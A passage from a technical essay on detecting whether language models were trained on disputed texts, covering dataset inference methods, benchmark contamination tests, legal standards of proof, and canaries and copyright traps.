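The method's main weakness is that it needs a matching held-out set. Zhao and colleagues, including Maini, showed this with 1,400 posts by a single blogger. They shuffled the posts to remove any difference in date or topic and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them for one epoch. They then ran LLM Dataset Inference on two sets of posts the model had never seen, using one as the suspect set and the other as the held-out set.

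The test gave a false positive for training, with a p-value of 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with ten or more. A classifier given only the text could barely distinguish the two sets, with an AUC of 0.52 at five passages per post and 0.59 at 25.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to the posts covering different subjects and therefore using different words. Passages from the same post are not independent, so the t-test overstates the evidence. If the scores of passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.1 and each post supplies 25 passages, then 1,000 passages provide only about as much evidence as 290 independent ones. An arbiter could reduce this problem by averaging the scores within each post and testing those averages, but a small archive might then have too few posts for the test.

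Braun proposes a strict standard for the comparison. If the developer had trained on neither set, someone who saw only the texts should do no better than chance at telling which set each came from. Randomly assigning texts to the two sets before training meets this standard exactly. Other options are to commission a matching set, as researchers did with GSM1k, which was written to resemble the maths problems in GSM8K, or to use a held-out part of the same corpus. Sets from different periods or websites do not qualify. Braun concludes that most benchmarks, the published sets of questions developers use to test their models, have no suitable comparison set. The blog posts suggest that the standard is also hard to check, since an AUC of 0.52 looks close enough to chance.

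### Writing a held-out set

If nobody kept suitable text back, a verifier can try to generate some. Zhao and colleagues do this in a method called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two pools. They then fine-tune a separate language model, Llama 3 8B, on the first pool to imitate the text. For each passage in the second pool, this model writes a new ending from the opening. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic ones the held-out set. The suspect model cannot have trained on the synthetic endings because they did not exist when it was trained.

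Simpler ways of generating text produced passages that were easy to tell from the originals. A small neural network could distinguish GPT-4's paraphrases from the original passages with an AUC of 0.99, partly because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. For the synthetic endings, the AUC was 0.52.

As the blog posts showed, even a difference that small can produce a false positive, so the method adds a control. Zhao and colleagues train one classifier to distinguish real from synthetic endings by their text alone, and a second using both the text and the suspect model's membership scores. If the suspect model never trained on the real endings, the second classifier should do no better than the first.

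Suppose the text-only classifier gives a synthetic ending a 52% chance of being synthetic and the real ending a 48% chance, a gap of 4 points. If the combined classifier gives them 56% and 44%, the gap is 12 points, and the extra 8 points are possible evidence of training. A t-test checks whether the combined classifier's average gap is larger across all pairs. Without this comparison to the text-only classifier, Zhao and colleagues got p-values below 0.001 both for a set the model had trained on and for one it had not.

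With it, the method classified both the seen and the unseen blog posts correctly, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.13. It was also correct on the seen and unseen parts of 16 subsets of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05. However, four of the 16 unseen parts had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

The control is only as good as the text-only classifier, a two-layer network trained on about 2,000 endings. The suspect model is far larger, so its scores may reflect signs of machine writing that the small classifier misses. The combined classifier could then outperform the text-only one even if the developer had never trained on the suspect set.

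### Adding examples from the same dataset

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs no held-out set. Michał Zawalski and co-workers proposed it in 2025, and Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, describe it step by step. The verifier computes the average log-probability of a text's tokens twice, once for the text alone and once with one or more other texts from the same dataset placed before it:

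Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after the other texts − average log-probability of x alone

On an unfamiliar dataset, the added examples usually raise the model's confidence because they show the dataset's format, vocabulary and style. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the examples add little new information and may disrupt its recall of the memorised text. The CoDeC score is the share of texts for which Δ is negative. If the added examples lower the model's confidence on 86 of 100 texts, the score is 0.86.

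A score above 0.8 counts as strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset, a score below 0.6 suggests that it was not, and anything in between is inconclusive. These cut-offs are rules of thumb. Unlike a p-value, a score of 0.86 does not indicate how often an unseen dataset would score at least that high.

The method also measures the model's familiarity with a kind of text. If a developer trained the model on one half of a uniform collection, examples from the other half would probably be just as uninformative, so both halves would score high.

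### Tests on realistic cases

LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference relied mainly on Pythia and the Pile, where thousands of texts are available. In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues tested both methods and CoDeC on cases closer to a real audit. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. They mainly wanted to know whether a developer had trained a model on a benchmark, which inflates the model's score on it.

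Benchmarks are small, and most are split into a training part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should not. The verifier has to tell these parts apart. Zarzecki and colleagues ran 335 evaluations, and only 201 (60%) were correct.

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four subsets of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
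| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, exam questions | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference did well when it had a matching held-out set. On Pythia, it produced no false positives and missed only one of the four subsets, the general web text, at every model size. This may be because Zarzecki and colleagues used only four membership scores, none of which compared the text with altered copies. Maini and colleagues had found such comparisons necessary for this subset.

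On OLMo 2, the method correctly flagged the training part of GSM8K for all three model sizes. But it also flagged the training parts of MMLU and DROP for all three, although the developers had trained on neither benchmark. The held-out sets were the benchmarks' own test parts. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test parts differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the method detected this difference.

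Developers use alignment data late in training to shape a model's behaviour. The method flagged the training part of a set of alignment data for all 11 versions of the Polish models, even though five were base models that had not yet reached that stage. A verifier could check for this kind of error by running the same two sets through a model known not to have trained on either. If the test flags that model too, the difference probably lies in the texts.

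The method also often failed to detect datasets that models had trained on. It detected one medical exam dataset in none of the seven models that had trained on it, and another in four of the seven. On the Polish models, it usually missed the instruction data, which had only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples available in each part.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did worse than always answering "not trained on", which would have been correct in 28 of the 47 cases. It flagged only one of the 19 datasets that the models had trained on, and it wrongly flagged the unseen part of the Pile's Hacker News text for all four Pythia models.

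The cause was mainly a shortage of text. With only 2,000 documents from each subset, the generator wrote poor imitations, which the text-only classifier could identify with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. The signal from training was too weak to improve on that score. Zarzecki and colleagues then switched to synthetic sets released by the method's authors, whose generator had trained on nearly all of each subset. With these, the AUC fell to around 0.55 or less for most of the sets. Correct results on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, and the false positives disappeared, but the method still detected only 7 of the 16 cases of training.

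CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile as training data at every model size, whether or not the model had trained on that part. Its score on the training part of GSM8K fell from 0.86 on the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.56 on the middle one and 0.17 on the largest, although all three had trained on it. CoDeC was better at distinguishing the Pile from benchmarks that the Pythia models had never trained on. The Pile's subsets scored well above those benchmarks, but the training and test parts of any one subset scored almost the same.

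Zarzecki and colleagues also ran LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC on commercial developers' models whose training data is not fully public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 on the training part of GSM8K. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family it did not flag, and the researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that set. The contrast between families is more informative than any single flag because the texts were the same for every model, but nobody could check whether the inference was right.

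### A better result with less access

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues had much more success with only black-box access in *Uncovering the Tells* (November 2026). They adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that return text without probabilities. They gave the model the beginning of a document and checked whether it predicted the next token correctly, then repeated the query preceded by excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset.

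The added text switches only about one in ten predictions between right and wrong. The score is the share of these switches that go from right to wrong. In a patent from the training data of one small Pythia model, the added text corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong, which gives a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09.

To save queries, the test covers at most 16 positions per document, chosen where the document repeats the longest runs of tokens from the added excerpts. With two queries per position and 100 documents per dataset, it takes at most 3,200 queries.

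On 11 open models that had not been fine-tuned, this method detected seen datasets in 116 of 129 tests and wrongly flagged unseen ones in 9 of 179. The 129 tests covered only 19 datasets: 13 parts of the Pile, each tested on nine models, and six parts of another corpus, Dolma, each tested on two. Six of the nine false flags were for the same collection of 2025 patents.

CoDeC detected 110 of the 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 unseen ones. But it was correct in fewer than half of its evaluations in the study by Zarzecki and colleagues. The two studies share two authors and differ mainly in the task they set.

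Lau and colleagues' seen datasets were large parts of a model's original training data, such as Wikipedia or GitHub code. Most of their unseen datasets came from later dates or different sources, such as BBC news from 2025 or recent maths competitions. They avoided comparing a corpus's training part with its validation part because, they argued, the two share too much text. Zarzecki and colleagues' tests required telling such parts apart, often for small datasets that developers had used in fine-tuning.

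The studies also set their thresholds differently. Zarzecki and colleagues applied CoDeC's standard cut-offs and did not count inconclusive results as correct. Lau and colleagues set the threshold for each model so that it flagged at most 5% of the unseen datasets on the other models. A verifier could use this second method only with datasets that are known to be unseen and resemble the ones in dispute.

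The seen and unseen datasets differ so much that the score might only reflect the kind of text. Lau and colleagues tested this in several ways. A text-only classifier partly separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.95 for their method. When set to flag at most 5% of unseen datasets, the classifier detected none of the seen ones.

In a more convincing test, they fine-tuned a small Pythia model for four epochs on GSM8K, on MBPP (a set of programming problems), on both, or on neither. A text classifier can separate these two datasets perfectly, but both scored low when the model had trained on neither (0.07 and 0.06) and high when it had trained on both (0.63 and 0.60). When the model had trained on only one dataset, only that dataset scored high.

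In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned 14 models on random selections of 16 datasets from after the Pile's cut-off date, producing 56 versions. The method detected 68% of the datasets used for fine-tuning at a false positive rate of 5%, and CoDeC detected 80%.

The score therefore responds to training, but these experiments included or excluded whole datasets, so they could not show whether training on half of a dataset would also raise the score of the other half. Lau and colleagues define the score as a measure of how similar a dataset is to the model's training data. A high score thus supports the claim that a developer trained on this dataset or on something much like it. That could be enough to question a statement that a model contains no patents, but it would not establish that the developer had used a particular company's copy of them.

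The method did not give usable results on commercial models. It requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, so that the model continues a document instead of answering a message, and some providers have withdrawn this feature from newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants anyway, and the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. On two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, datasets the developers had probably used scored close to material from 2026. More capable models also predict common text so well that the added excerpts rarely change an answer, which leaves few switches to count.

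### Looking inside the model

A verifier with white-box access could look for a stronger signal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish suspect from held-out texts by their activations. But activations also reflect topic and style, so a probe is just as vulnerable to a mismatch between the two sets.

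Braun's method tries to remove this effect by tracking how the probe's accuracy changes through the layers. In the first layer, before the model has done any computation on the text, the probe can use little more than the words themselves. If its accuracy rises in later layers, that may be because the model was trained on the text. Braun also measures the same change in accuracy between two halves of the held-out set, neither of which the model was trained on, and subtracts it.

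The subtraction was necessary because, on texts from different periods, the probe's accuracy could vary by up to 29 percentage points across layers even when the model had been trained on neither set. But when Braun re-estimated the amount to subtract using different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test result would vary by chance. One comparison had seemed significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun included this uncertainty, and the method returned no verdict.

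The method also found nothing in four well-matched comparisons on the Pile, or in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Braun leaves open whether these models contain any detectable signal of familiarity.

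## What a result proves when the developer disputes it

A publisher with a low p-value can show that a model scores its archive differently from some other set of texts. The developer can reply that the model would have given the same scores without training on the archive. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an outsider cannot rule this out, even with better membership tests.

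### The argument

The disputed text x can be one article or a whole archive. Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer collected x along with everything else, then flipped a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed it.

To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag x if the null hypothesis were true:

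false positive rate = Pr(the test flags x), over models trained on the same dataset without x

This probability is over training runs, because randomness in training produces different models, and a text can have a low loss under one and a higher loss under another. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train many models without x, which requires the rest of the dataset, the training procedure and a great deal of money. An outsider has none of these, so the accuser cannot bound the false positive rate, and the developer can maintain that the result is a false positive.

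In practice, testers have one model and estimate the false positive rate by running the test on other texts that the model was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues use an invented case to show how far off this estimate can be. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other text it was not trained on. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time, but a tester who tried it on 1,000 other non-members would see no false positives and report a rate close to zero.

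Real models are less extreme, but Hayes and colleagues did find that many LiRA verdicts depended on the order of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a way around this part of the problem. Suppose that, before the developer collected any data, the owner had picked x at random from N equally suitable texts and published only that one. The tester can then rank the model's loss on x among its losses on all N. If the developer did not train on x, and the choice of x did not affect the model in any other way, then:

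Pr(x is among the k lowest losses) ≤ k/N

With 1,000 candidates and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%, and no retraining is needed. The model may still behave oddly on one of the candidates, but the owner is unlikely to have picked that one.

The calculation requires a random choice and a model that is independent of that choice. A canary can meet both conditions because it is a random string that nobody has reason to quote. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim passages recovered from a model as evidence. They object to tests on ordinary text, where researchers have to find substitutes for the candidates that were never published.

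### Three substitutes they reject

One common substitute is text written after the model's training data ends. The developer cannot have trained on it, but the WikiMIA results showed that it differs from older text in ways any model can pick up. Zhang and colleagues go further than earlier critics. They argue that this distribution shift makes particular test sets unreliable and also prevents anyone from measuring how well any membership test, present or future, works on a production model.

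A more careful version uses only texts from just before and just after the cut-off date. Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers for OpenLLaMA, an open model whose data ends in February 2023. The narrow window reduces the shift, but it limits a verifier to testing texts published shortly before the cut-off. The official date may also be wrong, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its training sets may include some later data.

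The narrow window also makes the test weak. A cut-off of February 2023 only shows when the newest data was collected. If the developer had downloaded its scientific papers a year earlier, none of the papers in the window would be members, even if it had trained on thousands of older ones. Texts that have been on the web for years are also more likely to have been copied, and so memorised, than texts published in the last month.

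The third substitute is unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggested for their example of a writer and her books. A finished text is usually better written and more complete than its drafts, so a model might predict the finished text better without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues are more concerned that publishing a text changes what other people write.

In one thought experiment, J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt from the Harry Potter books and trains a model only on sources such as Wikipedia. The model would still predict the published text better than a copy with the other name, because its training data contains so much about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a model trained on the web of a world where Rowling had published the other version and every review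 and fan page matched it.

This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people quote or discuss an internal manual, so publishing it would have had little effect on the rest of the web. A verifier could estimate the effect by searching public text for quotations from the disputed work. The parties may also disagree about what they are trying to prove. If a model learned a chapter from quotations on other websites, its developer trained on the author's words but did not necessarily copy her book.

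### A verifier with legal powers

Zhang and colleagues assume an outsider who knows neither the dataset nor the training procedure, but a regulator or a court's expert may be able to demand both.

Such a verifier would do best to search the dataset for the disputed text, which would make the membership test secondary. But the developer might have handed over a different dataset from the one it used, so the verifier would also need checks on the training record. A membership test could add to those checks.

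Zhang and colleagues say that training new large models would be prohibitively expensive even for someone who knew everything except whether x was included. If the verifier simply ranks the suspect model among models trained without x, it needs at least 19 of them for a p-value of 0.05. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99, and nobody will train a leading commercial model that many times to settle a lawsuit.

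Retraining takes much less computing if the dispute concerns fine-tuning, because a verifier with the original model and the fine-tuning recipe could repeat only that stage without the disputed records. Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of small models for one study, so 99 short fine-tuning runs on a small model are feasible. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership inference where researchers control the training and can repeat it with and without particular records. For large models, then, their conclusion holds for the original training but is less secure for later stages.

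Legal access could also provide a proper held-out set. If the developer randomly set aside part of a corpus before training, the verifier can compare the model's behavior on the two parts without retraining, as long as near-copies did not end up in both. But a developer that denies having had a publisher's archive will not have a held-out part of it. The comparison is therefore better suited to confirming a developer's claim that it trained on a corpus than to proving an accusation that it did.

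### Error rates that depend on an assumption

Two 2026 papers try to give valid error rates without retraining the model. Niu and colleagues treat the model as fixed and ask how often their procedure would wrongly flag a document, rather than how often retraining would produce a misleading model.

The verifier divides each document into passages and computes several membership scores for each passage. A formula combines these scores, using weights learned from documents known to be in or out of the training data. The document's overall score gives extra weight to its most suspicious passages, because the signal may be confined to a few of them. The verifier then ranks this score among the scores of known non-members to get a p-value.

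The p-value is valid if the disputed document, assuming it is a non-member, is exchangeable with the comparison documents, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. The ranking argument of Zhang and colleagues relies on the same assumption, but also requires that someone made a random choice in advance.

Niu and colleagues also prove what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. Let δ be the largest difference between the probability of any event under the real scores and its probability under an ideal, exchangeable set. With 99 comparison documents and a threshold of 0.05:

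false positive rate ≤ 0.05 + δ

If δ is 0.02, the limit is 7%, which a court might accept, but if δ is 0.30, the limit is 35%. The theorem uses δ to quantify a vague complaint about mismatched texts, but the verifier can't get the value of δ from the theorem.

For a large collection, δ can also be large even when each document is only slightly unusual. Suppose the disputed documents are 0.1 standard deviations easier to predict than the comparison documents, for reasons unrelated to training. Compared with an ideal case with no such difference, δ is about 0.04 for one document and about 0.38 for 100 independent ones.

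In their experiments, Niu and colleagues knew which documents were members. They tested scientific papers from the Pile on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and their method caught 15.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. When half the papers in a collection were members, a test of the whole collection flagged it about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. When they tried to list the individual members while limiting the expected share of wrong entries to 10%, the list contained fewer than 10% of the members.

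The method did far better on a medical model that the researchers had fine-tuned for two epochs on about 90,000 questions and answers. It identified 53% of members at a 1% false positive rate. When half of a collection were members, its list included about three-quarters of those members.

The share of wrong entries stayed below 10% in these main experiments. But the non-members tested came from the same pool as the comparison documents, so the assumption held by design. When Niu and colleagues filled the medical comparison set with records that had long answers, the share of wrong entries rose above 10% in collections where few records were members. A developer's expert could point to many other differences that might have the same effect.

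Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, accept that the two sets differ and try to correct for it. They treat the difference as confounding, the problem medical researchers face when patients who chose a treatment were healthier to begin with. In their example, the known members are all books from before 2020 and the known non-members are all from after 2023. A classifier can separate these by vocabulary and topic even if the model's output is the same for every book and so leaks nothing.

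For each text, the verifier estimates a propensity score, the probability that the text is a member judging only from its contents. If the score is 0.9, a correct guess that the text is a member is hardly evidence about the model. Cebere and colleagues developed two corrections. One estimates how much of the apparent leak comes from overall differences between members and non-members, and subtracts that amount. The other adjusts the guess for each text separately and gives sharper results. Both need similar kinds of text in the two sets, because if every member is old and every non-member is new, the verifier cannot separate the model's effect from the date's.

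The corrections depend on the quality of the propensity scores, just as Zhao and colleagues' control depends on the quality of its text-only classifier. Cebere and colleagues allow for statistical uncertainty in the scores and provide a check for rejecting bad ones.

Their method starts with records known to be in a model's training data and calculates a lower limit on how much the model reveals about its training records. A regulator could use that limit to challenge a claim that a model protects patients' privacy, but not to settle whether the developer had trained on a disputed archive.

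Both papers replace an unknown error rate with one that is known if a stated assumption holds. This is useful in a dispute because experts can argue about the assumption and test parts of it. It is still weaker than a random choice made before training, which guarantees that the comparison is valid instead of assuming it.

### How a developer can contest a positive result

A developer can also challenge the test itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a trial with an auditor, a judge and the company under investigation. The auditor submits a list of records that the company allegedly trained on and shows that the test has a low false positive rate on a general set of records. The company responds with records that closely resemble those on the list but that everyone agrees were not in the training data. If the test flags most of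 these too, the judge dismisses the case.

In experiments on image classifiers, Rezaei and Liu found that membership inference tests could have a false positive rate several thousand times higher on records that resemble training data than on the full dataset. They conclude that the tests can identify groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which records in a group were used for training.

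They compare this with forensic science. Laboratories calculate the chance of a coincidental DNA match for the relevant population, because some genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. In one type of firearms study, the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the examiners' candidates, and the false positive rate was 0.02%. In a similar study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5%.

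Language models have a related problem. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on scientific papers also made unseen papers easier to predict. Text may be less vulnerable in another respect, because Duan and colleagues' tests often classified slightly altered members as non-members. The image results therefore show that a developer could raise this challenge, but the figure of several thousand does not apply to books.

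A verifier can prepare for the challenge by using lookalikes as the comparison set. The two sides should agree on how to choose the lookalikes before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the developer could search for the few non-members that the test gets wrong and present them as typical.

The company can also argue that it could have arrived at the same model without the disputed record. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed that a model's owner can produce a plausible training history that omits a record the owner did train on. This worked for at least 98.8% of records in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The method did not work for outliers, meaning records unlike the rest of the data.

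This defence is weaker than it looks because it shows that the model could have had a different training history, without showing that it did. To use it, the developer also has to produce a training record, which the verifier can examine. The experiments involved small image models and one disputed data record at a time. Using this defence for a publisher's whole archive would presumably be harder, particularly if nothing else in the dataset resembled it.

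### When a test finds nothing

A negative result does not prove that a developer did not use the data, though the developer may also present it as proof. As with a single document, the trace may have been too weak for the test to detect. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate how large a test must be before a negative result is strong evidence that the data was not used. They study benchmarks, but the calculation applies to any collection that a developer may have used in part.

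Let α be the share of the collection that the developer trained on and m the number of items the verifier tests. Let e be the strength of the signal, which is the standardised gap d from the pooling formula, here between seen and unseen items. The average score of the whole collection then shifts by αe standard deviations, while chance variation in that average is 1/√m. For a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest share that the test can find is about:

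α(min) = 2.486 / (e × √m)

Shihab and colleagues give these values:

| Signal strength e | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 78.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.50 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1.00 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

"None" means that the chance of detection would be below 80% even if the developer had used the entire collection.

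The first row is realistic for much ordinary text. A signal of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, and the simple scores that Banaei and colleagues tried without a reference model did no better than that on documents included once. A verifier who tests 1,000 such documents and finds nothing can conclude only that the developer probably used no more than about 79% of them.

Ruling out that a developer used a small share of a collection is extremely hard, because the test needs more items than most disputed collections contain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a developer used 1% of a collection, a verifier would need about 247,000 items if the signal is 0.5, and about 6.2 million if it is 0.1.

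A cleverer way of combining the same scores cannot remove the limit. Let ρ measure how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items, taking into account everything the verifier can observe about each one. Shihab and colleagues prove that, for any test:

chance of detection ≤ false positive rate + ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

With α = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 items, the last term is 0.08. A test with a 5% false positive rate would therefore have at most a 13% chance of detecting the training. If ρ is zero, the model behaves identically on seen and unseen items, so testing more items does not help.

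The planning formula was also too optimistic for small tests. Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of a small open model and a text collection that had passed their checks for a fair comparison. Tests of the size it recommended should have had an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance was between 1% and 74%. A slower method, which simulates the planned test on items of known status, gave chances between 78.5% and 92% in eight cases. It produced no recommended size in the ninth, where the formula's test had a 1% chance of detection.

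Both methods require the verifier to know e, and measuring e requires matched items that the model did and did not train on. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider testing a closed model generally cannot get such items. The outsider can still use the table to see what a negative result would mean under different assumptions about the signal. A verifier with legal powers could require the developer to supply known members and non-members, although the developer might choose members that the model remembers unusually well.

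The signal also depends on the form the data took in training. When Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on benchmark questions in four forms, the effect varied widely, and for one form they could not distinguish it from the effect of ordinary training. A developer that wants to hide its use of a dataset can weaken these tests, so a negative result is less reassuring when the developer had a motive to do so.

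This matters most for exclusion claims. Suppose a developer says it did not train on a restricted collection of 1,000 documents about dangerous pathogens. The verifier tests all of them with a signal of 0.5 and finds nothing. If the developer had used 100 of them, the test would have had only about a 48% chance of detecting it, and those 100 might be the most dangerous ones. The verifier can report that the developer probably used no more than about 16% of the collection, which is much weaker than the claim that it used none. A verifier checking a completeness claim would have the same problem with every collection it thought to test, and no result for any others.

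### Thirty-four O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 copyrighted books from O'Reilly Media. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three, founded the company, which publishes technical books. The researchers used DE-COP, a test that needs only a model's text output. They showed the model a passage from a book and three paraphrases, and asked which was the original. They then compared the results for books published before the model's training data ended with those for books published afterwards.

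GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.82 on text behind the publisher's paywall. This means that if we pair a book from before the cut-off with one from after it, GPT-4o recognised the earlier book better in 82% of pairs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, even with so few books. If half of them were on each side of the cut-off, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.68 to 0.96.

However, an AUC is not a false positive rate, and this is the first kind of comparison that Zhang and colleagues reject. They name DE-COP among the methods that rely on data known to be outside the training set. Older technical books cover older software, which a model may know well from manuals and forums, and this knowledge might help it pick out the authentic wording.

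The researchers partly addressed this by testing GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cut-off date, which scored about 0.5. If the dates of the books were enough to produce the result, the smaller model should also have scored above 0.5. But it may be worse at detecting differences between older and newer books.

The score for GPT-4o mini is also a negative result, but it does not show that OpenAI left the books out of that model's training data. A smaller model may have been trained on them and retained too little for the quiz to detect.

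The lookalike objection is weaker here than in many other cases, because the comparison books came from the same publisher and covered similar subjects. It would matter for new editions that reuse old chapters. OpenAI could also argue that passages and code samples from the books had reached its training data through public repositories, course notes or pirated copies. GPT-4o could then have recognised them even if OpenAI had copied nothing from behind the paywall.

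The study is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4o trained on text from some of these books, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI obtained it. A court could address both questions by ordering OpenAI to search its training data for the passages and disclose where each copy came from.

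## Marking data before it is released

O'Reilly Media could have made this dispute easier to settle by putting a canary, a random string, in each book before publishing it. A court's expert could then have compared GPT-4o's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings, instead of comparing older books with newer ones. If the paywalled copies and the free samples had contained different strings, the test might also have shown which copies OpenAI used.

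Other markers change letters or words in the data itself. All of them require the owner to act before release, but they put a firm limit on the false positive rate, which an outsider cannot get for unmarked data.

### The rank test

In the ranking test that Zhang and colleagues propose, the data owner picks a marker at random from a set X and publishes it with the data. A news publisher, for example, could add a random nine-digit number to each article. On a web page, the marker can be placed in the code, where readers do not see it but a scraper may collect it. The verifier later ranks the model's loss on the published marker among its losses on other markers from X.

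Suppose the developer never trained on the marker, and consider one finished model. At most k of the strings in X can be among its k lowest losses. The owner was equally likely to pick any string in X, so the chance of having picked one of those k is at most k/|X|. This is true of every model that training might have produced, so it is also true on average:

Pr(marker ranks in the top k) = sum over models f of Pr(f) × Pr(marker ranks in the top k under f) ≤ k/|X|

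There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the model was not trained on the published one, the probability that it is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Computing a billion losses is impractical, so the verifier can instead draw 99 alternatives at random. If the published number has the lowest loss of the 100, the p-value is 0.01. If it has the third lowest, the p-value is 0.03. A p-value of 0.001 would require at least 999 alternatives.

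The bound holds only if the owner chooses the marker uniformly at random and the model is independent of that choice. An owner who generates ten strings and publishes the most natural-looking one breaks the first condition, because that string may be easier for any model to predict. The second condition fails if the marker influences other text that the developer collects, as a memorable invented name might. If another website copies the whole article, including the marker, a positive result still shows that the developer trained on a copy, but not where the developer got it.

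A court would also need proof that the owner followed the procedure. An owner who hid 100 random strings in an archive could test them all and show the court only the best one, which would look like a 1% result even if the developer had trained on none of them. Depositing the marker and the rule for drawing alternatives with a third party before publication would prevent this. An owner who tests 20 models at a 1% threshold also has up to a 20% chance of making at least one false accusation.

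### Random strings and lookalike letters

The bound limits false accusations, but it does not ensure that the model will remember the marker. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied how many documents must carry the marker for the model to remember it. They appended the same random string to every document in a collection, then measured how many standard deviations the model's loss on that string was from its average loss on other random strings.

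In small models trained on 100 million tokens of the Pile, marking more documents strengthened the signal, but going beyond about 200 added little. Longer strings also helped, because the average loss over many characters varies less by chance. The researchers then marked 256 documents with an 80-character string and increased the amount of training text. The signal weakened in a 70-million-parameter model, but the loss on the string hardly changed in a 410-million-parameter one.

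For a larger test, they used strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking strings of digits and letters that a program computes from a file. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that appeared at least 90 times in the training data. One 128-character hash was about ten standard deviations from the average after only 12 appearances, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100. Two of the long hashes gave weak results despite appearing many times, because most of the repeats were in the same document, so an owner should spread a marker across documents.

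Their other marker replaces ordinary letters with characters that look identical but have different computer codes, so the model may receive "have" as three or four rare tokens instead of one common one. The owner randomly decides which letters to replace in each word of the vocabulary. In a collection of 256 documents, this marker was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, however, these markers weakened one another when several owners used them, because the model had then seen many of the possible spellings.

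### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried the same idea in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), using CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They put a different trap into each of 7,500 out-of-copyright books. Most traps were passages that another language model had generated. The training data included each book twice.

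The table gives the AUC for telling these traps apart from similar passages the researchers kept out of the training data. The score for each passage compares the model's loss with a reference model's.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

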